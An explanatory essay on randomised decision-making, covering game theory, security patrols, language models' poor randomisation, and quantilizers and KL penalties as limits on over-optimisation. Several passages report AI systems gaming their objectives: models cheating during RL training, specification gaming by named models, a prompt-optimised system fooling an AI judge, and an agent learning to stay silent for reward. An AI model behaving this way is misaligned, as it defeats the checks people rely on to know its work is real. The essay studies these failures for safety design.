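Giving the drug to every second patient would also produce balanced groups if patients arrived in no particular order. But a doctor who knew the order might delay enrolling a severely ill patient so that the patient got the drug. A concealed coin toss prevents this because the doctor cannot predict which patients will get the drug.

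A clinical trial is also a well-controlled form of exploration. The treatments have passed earlier safety tests, and the researchers publish the odds of being assigned to each one and can stop the trial early if one group does badly. An AI system that chose at random between two approved ways of answering customers would be exploring under much the same controls.

### Exploration in training language models

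Developers also rely on random sampling when they train language models by reinforcement learning. One common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples several answers to a problem, scores them, and makes the model more likely to produce answers that beat the group's average. If one answer in eight is correct and scores 1 while the rest score 0, the average is 0.125, so the correct answer is 0.875 above average and each of the others is 0.125 below. If all eight answers were identical, they would get the same score, and the model would learn nothing from them.

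Sampling more answers helps with hard problems. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has about a 34% chance of solving it at least once in eight independent attempts. But *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that the chance of finding a correct solution falls exponentially with the number of steps required. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes 20 steps correctly about 1% of the time and 40 steps about once in 7,500 attempts.

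Training tends to reduce the variety of a model's answers, because the model becomes more and more likely to repeat whatever has already worked. Researchers call this "entropy collapse". According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), raising the sampling temperature only postpones it. *Let it Calm* (2025) points out that a high temperature also produces more nonsense, and argues that variety is most useful near the beginning of an answer, before the model has settled on an approach.

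Random word choices may not produce different ideas, either. The survey warns that many different-looking answers follow the same strategy. To avoid this, *The Road Less Traveled* (2025) has the model draft different methods one after another before it writes out solutions, and reports greater variety and higher success rates. Other researchers reward unusual answers directly, although the survey notes that a model can earn some of these rewards by writing incoherent text.

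A wrong answer to a mathematics problem during training does no damage, so sampling freely is easy to justify. The greater danger is that the model will find a way to cheat and training will reinforce it. If a model cheats in one answer out of 1,000, sampling eight answers to each of 10,000 problems will produce about 80 cheats, and training will make any that pass the tests more likely. Stopping exploration would prevent some of these discoveries, but it would also prevent the model from finding better honest solutions, so improving the tests is the better remedy.

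## Randomising against an opponent

An agent explores because it doesn't yet know what its actions do. Even an agent that knows exactly what its actions will do can gain from choosing at random if an opponent is trying to predict its choice, because the outcome then depends partly on what the opponent expects.

### Matching pennies and the minimax theorem

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails without seeing the other's choice. The first player wins $1 from the second if the choices match and loses $1 to the second if they differ. If the first player follows a pattern, such as always choosing heads, they will lose every round once the opponent works it out.

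If the first player draws heads with probability p, their average winnings per round are 2p − 1 dollars when the opponent chooses heads and 1 − 2p dollars when the opponent chooses tails. An opponent who knows p will pick whichever is worse for the first player. At p = 0.6, the opponent picks tails and the first player loses an average of 20 cents a round. At p = 1/2, both averages are zero, so knowing p doesn't help the opponent.

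Game theorists call a choice made by drawing among actions with fixed probabilities a mixed strategy. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that such strategies give a guarantee in every game with two players, a finite number of actions and winnings that always equal the other side's losses:

max over p of [min over q of U(p, q)] = min over q of [max over p of U(p, q)] = v

Here p and q are the two players' mixed strategies and U is the first player's average payoff. The left side is the highest average payoff the first player can guarantee against an opponent who knows p. The middle is the lowest average payoff to which the second player can limit the first when the first knows q. The two are equal by the minimax theorem, and v is called the value of the game. In matching pennies, v is zero. A pair of strategies that achieves v is also a Nash equilibrium, which *Generative Evolutionary Meta-Solver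 (GEMS)* (2025) defines as a position from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

The guarantee covers the worst case, so the strategy that provides it can be a poor way to play against a weak opponent. Against somebody who chooses heads 80% of the time, a fair coin still averages zero, while always choosing heads would win 60 cents a round. But a player who always chooses heads can be exploited in turn. *StratFormer* (2026) measures this risk as a strategy's "exploitability", the extra payoff an opponent could get with the best possible response to it. The theorem also does not cover conflicts that can hurt both sides, such as when one side threatens a disaster.

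### One guard and two sites

Security problems have a similar structure, but with unequal stakes. Suppose one guard can protect only one of two sites at a time. The sites are worth 10 and 5 to an attacker if unguarded and nothing if guarded, and the owner loses whatever the attacker gains. If the guard is at the first site with probability g, an attack there gains 10(1 − g) on average and an attack on the second site gains 5g. The attacker watches for long enough to learn g, then attacks the site with the higher average gain.

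| Probability of guarding the first site | Average gain from attacking the first | Average gain from attacking the second | Owner's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 4/5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2/3 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 1/2 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

An owner who always guards the more valuable site loses 5 per attack. The owner does best by guarding that site with probability g = 2/3, which makes the two sites equally attractive to the attacker because 10(1 − g) = 5g. The average loss is then 3.33, even though the attacker knows the probabilities. No other plan can guarantee a smaller average loss, because an attacker who chooses the more valuable site with probability 1/3 causes an average loss of 3.33 whichever site the owner guards.

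The guard needs both randomness and the right proportions. Tossing a fair coin is no better here than always guarding the first site, because it leaves the more valuable site empty too often. A guard who repeats the cycle "first, first, second" spends the right proportion of nights at the first site, two-thirds, but an attacker who spots the cycle can always choose the empty one. The average loss is then (5 + 5 + 10)/3, or 6.67. An attacker who sees each night's random draw in advance does equally well, so a leaked random schedule is worse for this owner than always guarding the first site.

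### Patrols at Los Angeles airport

Police at Los Angeles International Airport used to alternate their vehicle checkpoints, so that one in use one day would be closed the next. In August 2007 they began a trial of ARMOR, a program that chooses checkpoints at random, and in November they extended it to dog patrols in the terminals. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) describes how the program works.

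ARMOR treats the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it before acting. In the researchers' small example, the leader chooses a row and the follower chooses a column. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first and the follower's second.

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If the leader and follower choose simultaneously, the leader plays A, because A gives the leader more than B whatever the follower does. The follower's best response is C, so the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to an even chance of A or B, the follower expects 0.5 from C and 1 from D. The follower therefore plays D and the leader averages 3.5, so a leader can gain by letting the follower know the odds.

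For each time slot, ARMOR goes through four steps:

1. It lists every combination of checkpoints the police could set up.
2. For each type of attacker, it assigns payoffs to both sides for every pairing of a combination with a target. These reflect the likely damage, the attacker's abilities and the volume of traffic, since heavy traffic makes an attacker harder to catch.
3. It finds the probabilities that give the police the highest expected payoff, assuming that every type of attacker knows them and responds with its own best choice.
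4. It draws one combination according to those probabilities.

If there are two checkpoints to place, and locations A and B are more valuable than location C, the program might choose A and B 70% of the time, A and C 15% of the time, and B and C 15% of the time. The largest dog-patrol problem had 784 possible assignments, and the program solved it for four types of attacker within 80 seconds.

Officers can force or forbid a checkpoint, for example because of a tip-off. If they forbid C, its probability moves to A and B. Frequent overrides would bring back human habits, so ARMOR warns officers when they force an unlikely combination or forbid a likely one, but leaves the decision to them.

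There is little evidence that ARMOR made the airport safer. In one simulated comparison, the police scored −1.72 with ARMOR's probabilities and −2.11 with equal probabilities for every option. In another, three dog teams scheduled by ARMOR outscored six assigned with equal probabilities. But these scores come from the same model of attackers that ARMOR uses to set its probabilities, so they show how much the weighting helps if that model is right.

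Two weeks of records from the airport confirm that the schedule varied, with one checkpoint's share of use rising from under 5% to about 24%. Police also made several arrests at ARMOR's checkpoints, typically involving cars carrying weapons. Pita and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a controlled experiment, and nobody knows how many arrests the old rota would have produced. Terrorist attacks on a single airport are so rare that even several years without one would be little evidence that ARMOR works.

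The US Coast Guard began using a related program, PROTECT, for patrols in the port of Boston in 2011. A team assessed the patrols from an attacker's point of view before and after the change, and judged the later patrols a stronger deterrent. This is more direct evidence than ARMOR's simulations, but it rests on the judgement of mock attackers in one port, and other things may have changed between the two assessments.

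### Keys and memory layouts

Encryption programs also combine public rules with a secret draw. Anyone can read the program, and every user runs the same steps. Only the key, a number drawn at random, is secret. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A computer testing a trillion keys a second since the beginning of the universe would have tried roughly one in a billion of them.

Cryptographers assume that the enemy knows everything about a system except the key. Users can replace a stolen key in seconds, but replacing a leaked method could take years. Outside experts also cannot check a secret method for faults.

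Operating systems randomise where programs sit in memory for a similar reason. Many attacks exploit a bug to make a program jump to instructions that help the attacker, who must know where those instructions are in memory. With address space layout randomisation, the operating system picks new random locations for a program's parts when the program starts. The program's rules stay the same, but an attacker who guesses the wrong address will usually only crash it.

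The protection depends on how many layouts are possible and how often the attacker can guess. In 2004, researchers took under four minutes on average to break into a web server that had about 65,000 possible layouts. The server replaced each crashed process with another that had the same layout, so every wrong guess ruled out one possibility. Choosing a new layout after each crash would only have doubled the average number of guesses. Far more possible layouts, or an alarm after the first few crashes, would have helped much more.

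### Known odds and a secret draw

Aguirre worried that an enemy could exploit a weapon that its own commanders can predict. The guard and ARMOR avoid much of this problem because overseers can approve every allowed action and its probability before the system draws one at random. Opponents may know the probabilities too, but they cannot see which action was drawn until it is too late to use the information.

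Randomising works only if every action on the list is acceptable, because any of them may be drawn. It cannot help where only one action is acceptable, as when a patient needs a particular dose of a drug. Overseers who need to prepare for the next action can see the draw early, but each person who sees it could leak it.

Overseers also need a way to check the draws afterwards. Otherwise, a guard who took a bribe to stay away on Tuesday could claim that the draw had sent him elsewhere. If the system records its seed, an auditor can replay the draw and check that the guard went where it sent him. The operator can also publish a cryptographic hash of the seed beforehand and reveal the seed later, so that outsiders can confirm nobody swapped it.

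An opponent can sometimes defeat randomness by collecting many samples. For example, a payroll system might hide each salary by adding a new random error of about £5,000 to every answer. One answer reveals little, but the average of 10,000 answers will typically be within £50 of the true salary, because the errors cancel out. The system could resist this by limiting the number of questions or reusing the same error each time it is asked about a given salary.

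An attacker who watches the guard for 10,000 nights learns only that g is 2/3, which the owner assumed the attacker would know. Repeated attempts are more dangerous than watching. If an attacker loses nothing when caught, and has a one in three chance of finding the first site unguarded each time, the chance of at least one success in five tries is 87%. A random schedule therefore protects much better when the attacker loses something by failing, or when the owner strengthens the defences after a failed attempt.

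### Death in Damascus

The most extreme opponent is one who can predict your choice perfectly. *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978) explores this case through an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day and says their appointment was always in Aleppo. In the version quoted in *Death in Damascus*, a page of notes on the chapter, Death works from an appointment book compiled weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions. A person dies only if the book names the city where he will be.

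The man cannot settle on a plan. The surer he is that he will stay in Damascus, the more reason he has to expect Death there and leave for Aleppo. Once he plans to leave, the same reasoning favours staying.

Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, value the man's life at $1,000 and ask whether tossing a coin to choose a city would help him avoid Death. If Death can foresee how the coin will land, the toss doesn't help, because Death's book will already name the city the coin selects. If Death can foresee that the man will toss the coin but not how it will land, he has a 50% chance of surviving. When the coin costs $1 and travel is free, the toss is worth $499 on average, while choosing a city outright is worth nothing against a perfect predictor.

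The coin is worth buying as long as Death predicts an outright choice correctly more than 50.1% of the time. If Death is right with probability a, an outright choice is worth $1,000(1 − a), which is less than the $499 from using the coin whenever a is above 50.1%.

Even so, causal decision theory, a leading theory of rational choice, seems to imply that the man should reject the coin. On this theory, an action's value depends on what it would cause, and nothing he does now can change the appointment. Let q be the probability that Death is in Damascus. Staying is worth $1,000(1 − q) and leaving is worth $1,000q, so whatever q is, at least one of them is worth $500 or more, while the coin is worth $499. The philosopher Arif Ahmed presented this in 2014 as a counterexample to the theory, since a man who follows it is certain to die.

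Levinstein and Soares agree that he should buy the coin. Under their alternative, functional decision theory, an agent considers what would follow if its decision procedure gave one answer instead of another. If Death predicts the man by modelling that procedure, Death will be in Aleppo if the procedure picks Aleppo, but can only guess where the man will go if the procedure has him buy the coin.

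The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends causal decision theory in a blog post, *Dicing with death*. He points out that the man's own deliberation changes q, and that a man who stays undecided will still end up in one of the two cities. Whatever breaks the tie acts as a second coin, so the value of the first coin depends on which of the two coins Death can predict.

| What Death can predict | Survival if the man stays undecided | Survival if he tosses the coin |
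|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 50% |
| Only the coin | 50% | 0% |
| Only the tie-break | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

Paying for the coin makes sense only in the third case. Schwarz concedes that no choice may be acceptable under causal decision theory in that case, but argues that tossing the coin is still the best option.

In *On Dicing with Death*, Lu objects that the story needs to explain how Death could predict everything about a person except a coin toss, and doubts that the case for tossing the coin would still hold once this was properly explained. The explanation is easier for software, because an opponent who has a copy of the program, its inputs and its seed can run it in advance. The draw is unpredictable if the opponent doesn't have the seed.

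### Language models as a source of randomness

Language models can fail to make random choices when asked, even though they sample their words at random. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked eight models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. When the stated probability was 49%, the models answered "0" almost every time. Raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's temperature to 2 made essentially no difference.

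This is probably because the model gives nearly all the next-token probability to whichever answer it was asked to give more often. If "0" is 100 million times as likely as "1" at temperature 1, it is still 10,000 times as likely at temperature 2.

Asking a model for several draws in one reply brought the overall proportions closer to the target, but made each draw depend on the earlier ones. Yang and Zhang asked for ten draws, each with a 15% chance of being "1". Independent draws would contain exactly one "1" about 35% of the time, but most of the models produced exactly one "1" far more often. An opponent who notices this pattern can predict the later draws from the earlier ones.

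Yang and Zhang also used a version of matching pennies in which the correct strategy is to choose heads 40% of the time. The models could work out the right mixture but did not play it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 switched abruptly from one option to the other as the correct probability passed 50%. A player who always chooses tails in this game loses $1 a round to an opponent who chooses heads.

In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 probability distributions. When they requested 1,000 numbers one at a time in separate conversations, 10 of the 11 models failed on every distribution. When they requested all 1,000 in one reply, the median model passed 7% of the tests and the best passed 40%. The tests were strict enough that a model asked for a 70% chance would fail if its rate fell outside roughly 66%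 to 74%, so a failed test doesn't always mean a large bias.

The results also vary with the task. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that most models produced nearly uniform four-digit PINs. But when asked for integers from −10 to 10, most favoured 3 and 7, positive or negative. Some models' simulated coin tosses were fair in one language and heavily biased in another. An opponent who can influence the wording of a prompt may therefore be able to influence the model's choice.

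Weak randomisation can go unnoticed in a model that otherwise plays very well. *GENSTRAT* (2026) had ten models play games against opponents that followed an equilibrium strategy. GPT-6 Astra chose an action that lost no value in 99.1% of its decisions, but the models typically did not randomise as equilibrium play requires. This is possible because all the actions a player should mix between are equally good against an equilibrium opponent. The guard loses 3.33 on average at either site when the attacker mixes correctly, so always guarding the first site does no worse than mixing until the attacker notices and adapts.

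*Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) suggests that opponents might quickly notice patterns in a model's choices, since relatively few observations were enough for an opponent to earn better-than-equilibrium payoffs. What an opponent learns from one company's agent could also work against other agents built on the same model with similar prompts.

An external random number generator solves part of the problem. With access to one, every model in *Do Language Models Mix?* came close to the probabilities the researchers prescribed. But access did not ensure equilibrium play when a model had to choose the probabilities itself, and the model could still ignore the generator.

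It is safer if designers fix the list of actions and their probabilities, or have ordinary software calculate them as ARMOR does, and separate code draws an action and carries it out. Engineers can test that code without running the model. The model should also be unable to trigger another draw. If it can make up to ten draws to get a particular action that has a probability of 10%, it will get that action about 65% of the time.

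## Choosing at random among good actions to limit over-optimisation

An agent with no opponent may still have a reason to choose at random if its designers have given it a slightly wrong objective, because the action with the highest score may be the one whose score is most inaccurate. If the objective is correct, a random choice cannot beat the best fixed choice.

### Why the top score is often wrong

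Suppose the warehouse robot has 1,000 plans that would each deliver 100 parcels an hour, but its estimate for each plan is typically off by about 10. The highest estimate will be about 132, but that plan will still deliver only 100, because by choosing the highest estimate the robot has chosen the largest overestimate.

That mistake does no harm, since all the plans are equally good. Errors matter more when the overrated plans tend to be harmful. Parcels per hour is a proxy objective that leaves out injuries and breakages, so a plan that gains speed by ignoring them gets a high score. A more thorough search makes the problem worse because it is more likely to find such plans. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

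In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) gives the example of a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. It got a high score by circling endlessly to hit the same boost, and never finished the race. Current language models behave in similar ways. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight kinds of task in which a model can score well by doing something its designers did not intend. Every model they tested did so at a non-negligible rate in most of the eight. Grok 4 did so most often and Claude models least often. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks substantially increased the rate, and precautions at the time of use reduced it but did not eliminate it.

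### How a quantilizer chooses

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, proposed a way to limit this damage in a paper for a 2016 workshop. Her "quantilizer" draws at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, which is a reference set of actions with their probabilities. With q = 0.1, a quantilizer that plans deliveries would do the following:

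1. It starts from how often competent human drivers would choose each plan.
2. It ranks the plans by parcels per hour.
3. It works down the ranking until the plans it has counted make up 10% of the drivers' choices. If a plan would take the total past 10%, it counts only the part that fits.
4. It draws one of the counted plans at random, in proportion to the share it counted.

| Plan | Parcels per hour | Human drivers | 0.1-quantilizer | Maximiser |
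|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed through the staff walkway | 300 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 100% |
| Combine two orders in one trip | 140 | 3.99% | 39.9% | 0% |
| Take a shorter aisle | 120 | 10% | 60% | 0% |
| Follow the standard route | 100 | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Go the long way round | 80 | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The quantilizer averages about 128 parcels an hour, compared with 102 for the drivers. A maximiser would score 300 and endanger the staff on every trip.

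The designers choose q. At q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the drivers exactly. As q approaches zero, it turns into a maximiser that considers only plans the drivers might conceivably choose.

### The limit on hidden harm

Let D(a) be the base probability of action a and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. If the quantilizer counts all of an action, Q(a) = D(a)/q. If it counts only part, Q(a) is smaller than that, and if it counts none, Q(a) is zero. So for every action,

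Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of an action, meaning any harm that the proxy leaves out, and suppose it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected hidden cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected hidden cost of the base distribution

According to MIRI's *New paper*, which summarises Taylor's work, a 0.1-quantilizer does at most 10 times as much harm on average as the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. The designers need to know only that the base distribution does little harm on average, not which actions are harmful.

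In the example, human drivers speed through the walkway once in 10,000 trips and the quantilizer does so once in 1,000. Over 100 independent trips, the quantilizer has about a 9.5% chance of doing so at least once (1 − 0.999^100), compared with 1% for the drivers. Over 1,000 trips, the quantilizer's chance rises to 63%. A quantilizer is therefore better suited to making a small number of decisions, or decisions whose harms people can repair, than to making thousands of decisions a day, any of which could kill someone.

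The limit also shows how to choose q. Suppose the drivers do hidden harm equivalent to losing one parcel an hour on average, and nobody knows which plans cause it. In the worst case, all of it comes from the plans the quantilizer chooses from.

| q | Average parcels per hour | Highest possible hidden cost | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101.6 | 1 | 100.6 |
| 0.1 | 128.2 | 10 | 118.2 |
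| 0.01 | 141.6 | 100 | 41.6 |
| 0.0001 | 300 | 10,000 | −9,700 |

Of these four settings, 0.1 gives the best guarantee. If the hidden harm caused by the drivers averaged more than about 3 parcels an hour, the designers would get a better guarantee by imitating the drivers.

The limit also helps with an objection to "satisficers", agents that accept any action whose score is good enough. A satisficer might build a maximiser to act for it, since that would be an effective way to get a good score. A quantilizer based on human drivers would rarely do this, because human drivers almost never write and launch programs that maximise deliveries regardless of the consequences.

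### When quantilizing is the best strategy

Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on hidden costs gets a higher average proxy score. Designers who don't know where the hidden costs are must allow for all of them coming from a single action. To keep the cost within 1/q times the base cost in every such case, a strategy can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it is in the base distribution. A quantilizer gets the highest score under that cap by giving the highest-scoring action as much probability as the cap allows, then the second highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to one.

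Carey points out that some other ways of combining imitation and optimisation lack this protection. For example, an agent might maximise a weighted sum of the proxy score and resemblance to human behaviour. If it always chooses an action with a base probability of 1 in 10,000, it makes that action 10,000 times as likely.

The result depends on an assumption about hidden effects, which is that they can be much worse than expected but not much better. Carey gives a more general version. If the hidden effects in the base distribution average at least −k, and no action's hidden effect is better than +c, then

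true result ≥ average proxy score − k/q − c(1 − q)/q

With k = 1 and q = 0.1, the worst possible hidden loss is 10 if c is 0, 19 if c is 1, and 910 if c is 100. The loss grows with c because large hidden benefits can cancel out large hidden costs in the base average. Suppose half of people's ordinary actions have a hidden effect of +1,000 and the other half −1,000. The average is zero, so the base distribution looks safe, but a 0.1-quantilizer might draw only from the harmful half. If hidden effects can be much better than expected but not much worse, either imitation or plain maximisation gives the best guarantee. If they can be extreme in both directions, only imitation gives any guarantee.

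This assumption seems reasonable for a delivery, where a plan may cause an unforeseen injury but is unlikely to bring an equally large unforeseen benefit. It is much less plausible for an agent that advises a government, since ordinary policies can turn out far better or far worse than anyone expected.

LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* lists a discussion of why quantilizers do not also cut off the very highest scores. In the delivery example, removing the top 0.01% would eliminate the walkway plan and lose little else. But it would not improve the worst-case guarantee, because the hidden harm could just as well lie in the remaining plans. This cutoff makes sense only if designers have reason to believe that the highest scores are the most inflated, as Goodhart's law suggests they often will be.

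### What the early experiments found

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes a small test, one of the first, on a grid with up to four squares that gave a true reward of 0.9 and one faulty square that displayed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. After a million steps, a standard learning agent was spending almost all its time on the faulty square. Quantilizing agents collected a similar displayed reward but a much higher true reward, though their true reward also varied much more.

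Carey tested quantilizers in three computer games, using recordings of people playing them. He trained the quantilizers to imitate only the recordings with the highest proxy scores, and compared them with an agent that imitated all the recordings and another that learned to maximise the proxy.

| Task | Proxy objective | What the maximiser did | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
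| Mountain Car: drive to a finish line | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper: make a simulated robot hop forward | How far the robot leaned forward | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 0.01, little better at larger values |
| Video Pinball: score points without trapping the ball | Points | Trapped the ball, which scored points indefinitely | Somewhat worse |

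The quantilizers got a higher true reward than the maximiser in all three games, but in two of them imitating people would have worked about as well. The results also fit the theory poorly. Only Video Pinball met the condition for Taylor's guarantee, because the hidden effect there could only lower the score, yet the quantilizers did best in Hopper. One reason may be a shortage of data, since Carey had 380 recorded games of Video Pinball and the top 1% was only about four games. The paper is also inconsistent about which values of q he tested.

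LessWrong's page on the quantilizer, last edited in December 2024, still describes it as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. More recent experiments have mostly been on methods that language model developers already use, some of which limit optimisation in a similar way.

### Best-of-N sampling

In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers to a request, a scoring program rates them, and the user gets the highest-rated one. An answer with base probability D(a) has at most an N × D(a) chance of appearing among the N, so the method can't make any answer more than N times as likely. Best-of-10 therefore has the same tenfold cap as a 0.1-quantilizer. If used to choose delivery plans, it would pick the walkway plan about once in 1,000 trips.

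The quantilizer gets better scores under the same cap. Its choices average the 95th percentile of the base distribution, compared with about the 91st for best-of-10, because ten draws sometimes include nothing very good. Designers can build a quantilizer by having a model write 1,000 answers, keeping the 100 with the highest scores and picking one of those at random. The cap still holds, because the 1,000 answers contain 1,000 × D(a) copies of answer a on average, and each copy has at most a 1 in 100 chance of being the final choice. A q of one in a million would take at least a million samples per decision.

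Researchers often measure how far a method departs from the base model by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of

ln(new probability / base probability)

over the answers that the new method gives. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, cites a proof that for best-of-N this is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N. It comes to 1.4 for N = 10 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. Over the same range, the chance of the walkway plan rises from 0.1% to about 9.5%. An average over all answers can therefore grow slowly while one rare, high-scoring answer becomes far more common.

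Some errors in a scorer do no damage, however hard the system searches. As Wahi notes, a scorer that rates every answer five points too high still ranks them correctly. Best-of-N becomes vulnerable when the scorer is accurate only for typical answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) addresses this problem by subtracting a penalty from the scores of unusual answers. If a strange answer scores 9 with a penalty of 3 and an ordinary one scores 8 with a penalty of 0.5, the system returns the ordinary one. This works only if the program that sets the penalties recognises which answers are unusual.

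### Penalties and heavy-tailed errors

Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning usually penalise it for departing from the model they started with. Training then aims for the highest value of

average proxy reward − β × KL divergence from the base model

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this can fail completely, depending on how common very large errors are in the proxy. They treat the proxy reward as the true value of an answer plus an error. If the error is "light-tailed", large errors become rare exponentially fast as their size grows. If it is "heavy-tailed", they become rare more slowly than that, so huge errors are still reasonably likely.

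Suppose a model adds 10 to its average proxy reward by occasionally giving an answer with an enormous score. An answer that scores 1,000 would have to appear 1% of the time, and one that scores a million only 0.001% of the time. The KL divergence this adds is roughly α ln(α / base probability), where α is how often the answer appears.

| Score of the extreme answer | How often it must appear | KL divergence if its base probability is 1/score² | KL divergence if its base probability is e^(−score) |
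|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.09 | 9.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00016 | 10.0 |

In the heavy-tailed case (third column), the penalty shrinks towards zero as the score rises. The model can get arbitrarily high proxy reward while behaving almost exactly like the base model, and its answers are no more valuable than before. In the light-tailed case, the penalty stays near 10. Kwa and colleagues prove that if light-tailed errors are also independent of the answers' true value, and that value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty can raise the true value as high as the designers want.

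A quantilizer would rule out both heavy-tailed strategies in the table, because those strategies make the extreme answer 10,000 times and 10 million times as likely. But a quantilizer can still fail to be useful. Kwa and colleagues also consider an agent that picks at random among all answers that score above a threshold, which is nearly a quantilizer. If the errors are independent and have a much heavier tail than the true values, then as the threshold rises, the average true value of the agent's choices falls back to the base model's.

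For example, suppose one answer in 1,000 gets a hugely inflated score unrelated to its quality, and the scorer rates the rest accurately. A 0.1-quantilizer gives one of these inflated answers 1% of the time, a 0.01-quantilizer 10% of the time, and a 0.001-quantilizer every time. If quality follows a bell curve, their answers average 1.7, 2.4 and 0 standard deviations above the base average, respectively. Lowering q therefore improves quality at first, then eliminates the gain. Even the 0.001-quantilizer does no worse than the base model here, because the inflated answers are ordinary answers with wrong scores. If they were harmful, the 1/q cap would still limit the harm.

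Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, the programs that score answers during training. The scores of 16,000 answers written by a Llama model looked light-tailed, but the result for 30,000 random token strings was less clear for one of the reward models. They also searched directly for text with an extreme score. The highest-scoring text they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would have added more than 13 to the KL divergence, and it would have raised the average reward by only a few hundredths of a point.

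These results suggest that heavy-tailed errors are not a serious problem for those reward models. The researchers warn that the errors are probably not independent of quality in practice, and that future rewards may have heavier tails. Heavier tails seem more likely for an agent whose reward is money or followers than for one whose reward is a rating on a fixed scale, because wealth and popularity are heavy-tailed.

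### If the base distribution is unsafe

These caps are all relative to the base distribution. If human drivers took a dangerous shortcut on 5% of trips and the shortcut had the highest score, a 0.1-quantilizer would take it on half of its trips. If human drivers took it on 10% of trips, the quantilizer would take it every time.

Behaviour that fools a scorer can be close to normal behaviour. Wahi describes a system whose task was to identify defects. Automatically revising its instructions raised the share of explanations that passed an AI judge from 23.1% to 80.0%, but its precision at identifying defects did not improve. The revised instructions had copied vocabulary that the judge scored highly.

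Designers will rarely have an exact record of what competent people would do, so they would probably use a model trained to imitate people as the base. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can go wrong. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator has not seen enough to rule out actions that people would never take, so it gives them some probability, and gives more to simple behaviour than to complicated behaviour. If people would do something once in a billion times but the imitator puts it at one in 10,000, a 0.1-quantilizer based on the imitator could do it once in 1,000 times, instead of once in 100 million.

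The paper concerns KL penalties, which it describes as closely related to quantilizing. It proves that once something simple and unprecedented has happened, an idealised agent can get close to the maximum reward with only a small KL divergence from the imitator it is penalised for departing from. More training data barely helps, because simple, unprecedented events keep occurring.

The researchers also tested a weaker version of the idea on Mixtral, an open language model. An agent built on it played a teacher and earned reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum. With a total KL budget of 20 per conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, so the student said nothing either. With a budget of 10, it did this less consistently. A budget of 10 is enough to make something that happens in one conversation in 22,000 happen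 in every conversation. The researchers doubt that the teacher kept silent in even one in 22,000 of the training conversations, so the original Mixtral model probably overestimated the chance of silence. Another language model preferred the original Mixtral teacher in 85% of comparisons with the budget-10 agent and 89% with the budget-20 agent.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of how people behave and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If any model gives an action zero probability, the agent never takes it. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and the agent asks a person for help the rest of the time. As long as the set includes an accurate model of people, the agent never overestimates how likely a person is to take an action. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

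A very accurate imitator causes the opposite problem. If it predicts that a driver will follow the standard route 99.9% of the time, a 0.01-quantilizer built on it will still follow that route on at least 90% of trips. The quantilizer would be safe, but its designers would gain little from it.

### Small steps that add up

Quantilizing limits how much more likely a single decision can become than under the base distribution, but when an agent quantilizes each decision separately, the limit for the whole series grows exponentially. Suppose an agent buys or sells one share every minute, and each option has a probability of 1/2 in the base distribution. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 always takes the higher-scoring option, which makes that option only twice as likely at each step. Over 20 minutes, though, it can carry out any sequence of trades, each of which the base distribution would produce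 about once in a million times. In general, T separate decisions can make a plan up to (1/q)^T times as likely as under the base distribution.

Choosing each step with a quantilizer adds no extra harm if each step causes its harm separately, because the total harm is then still at most 1/q times the base total. It is dangerous when the harm comes from the steps in combination, as when a series of ordinary-looking trades manipulates the market. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

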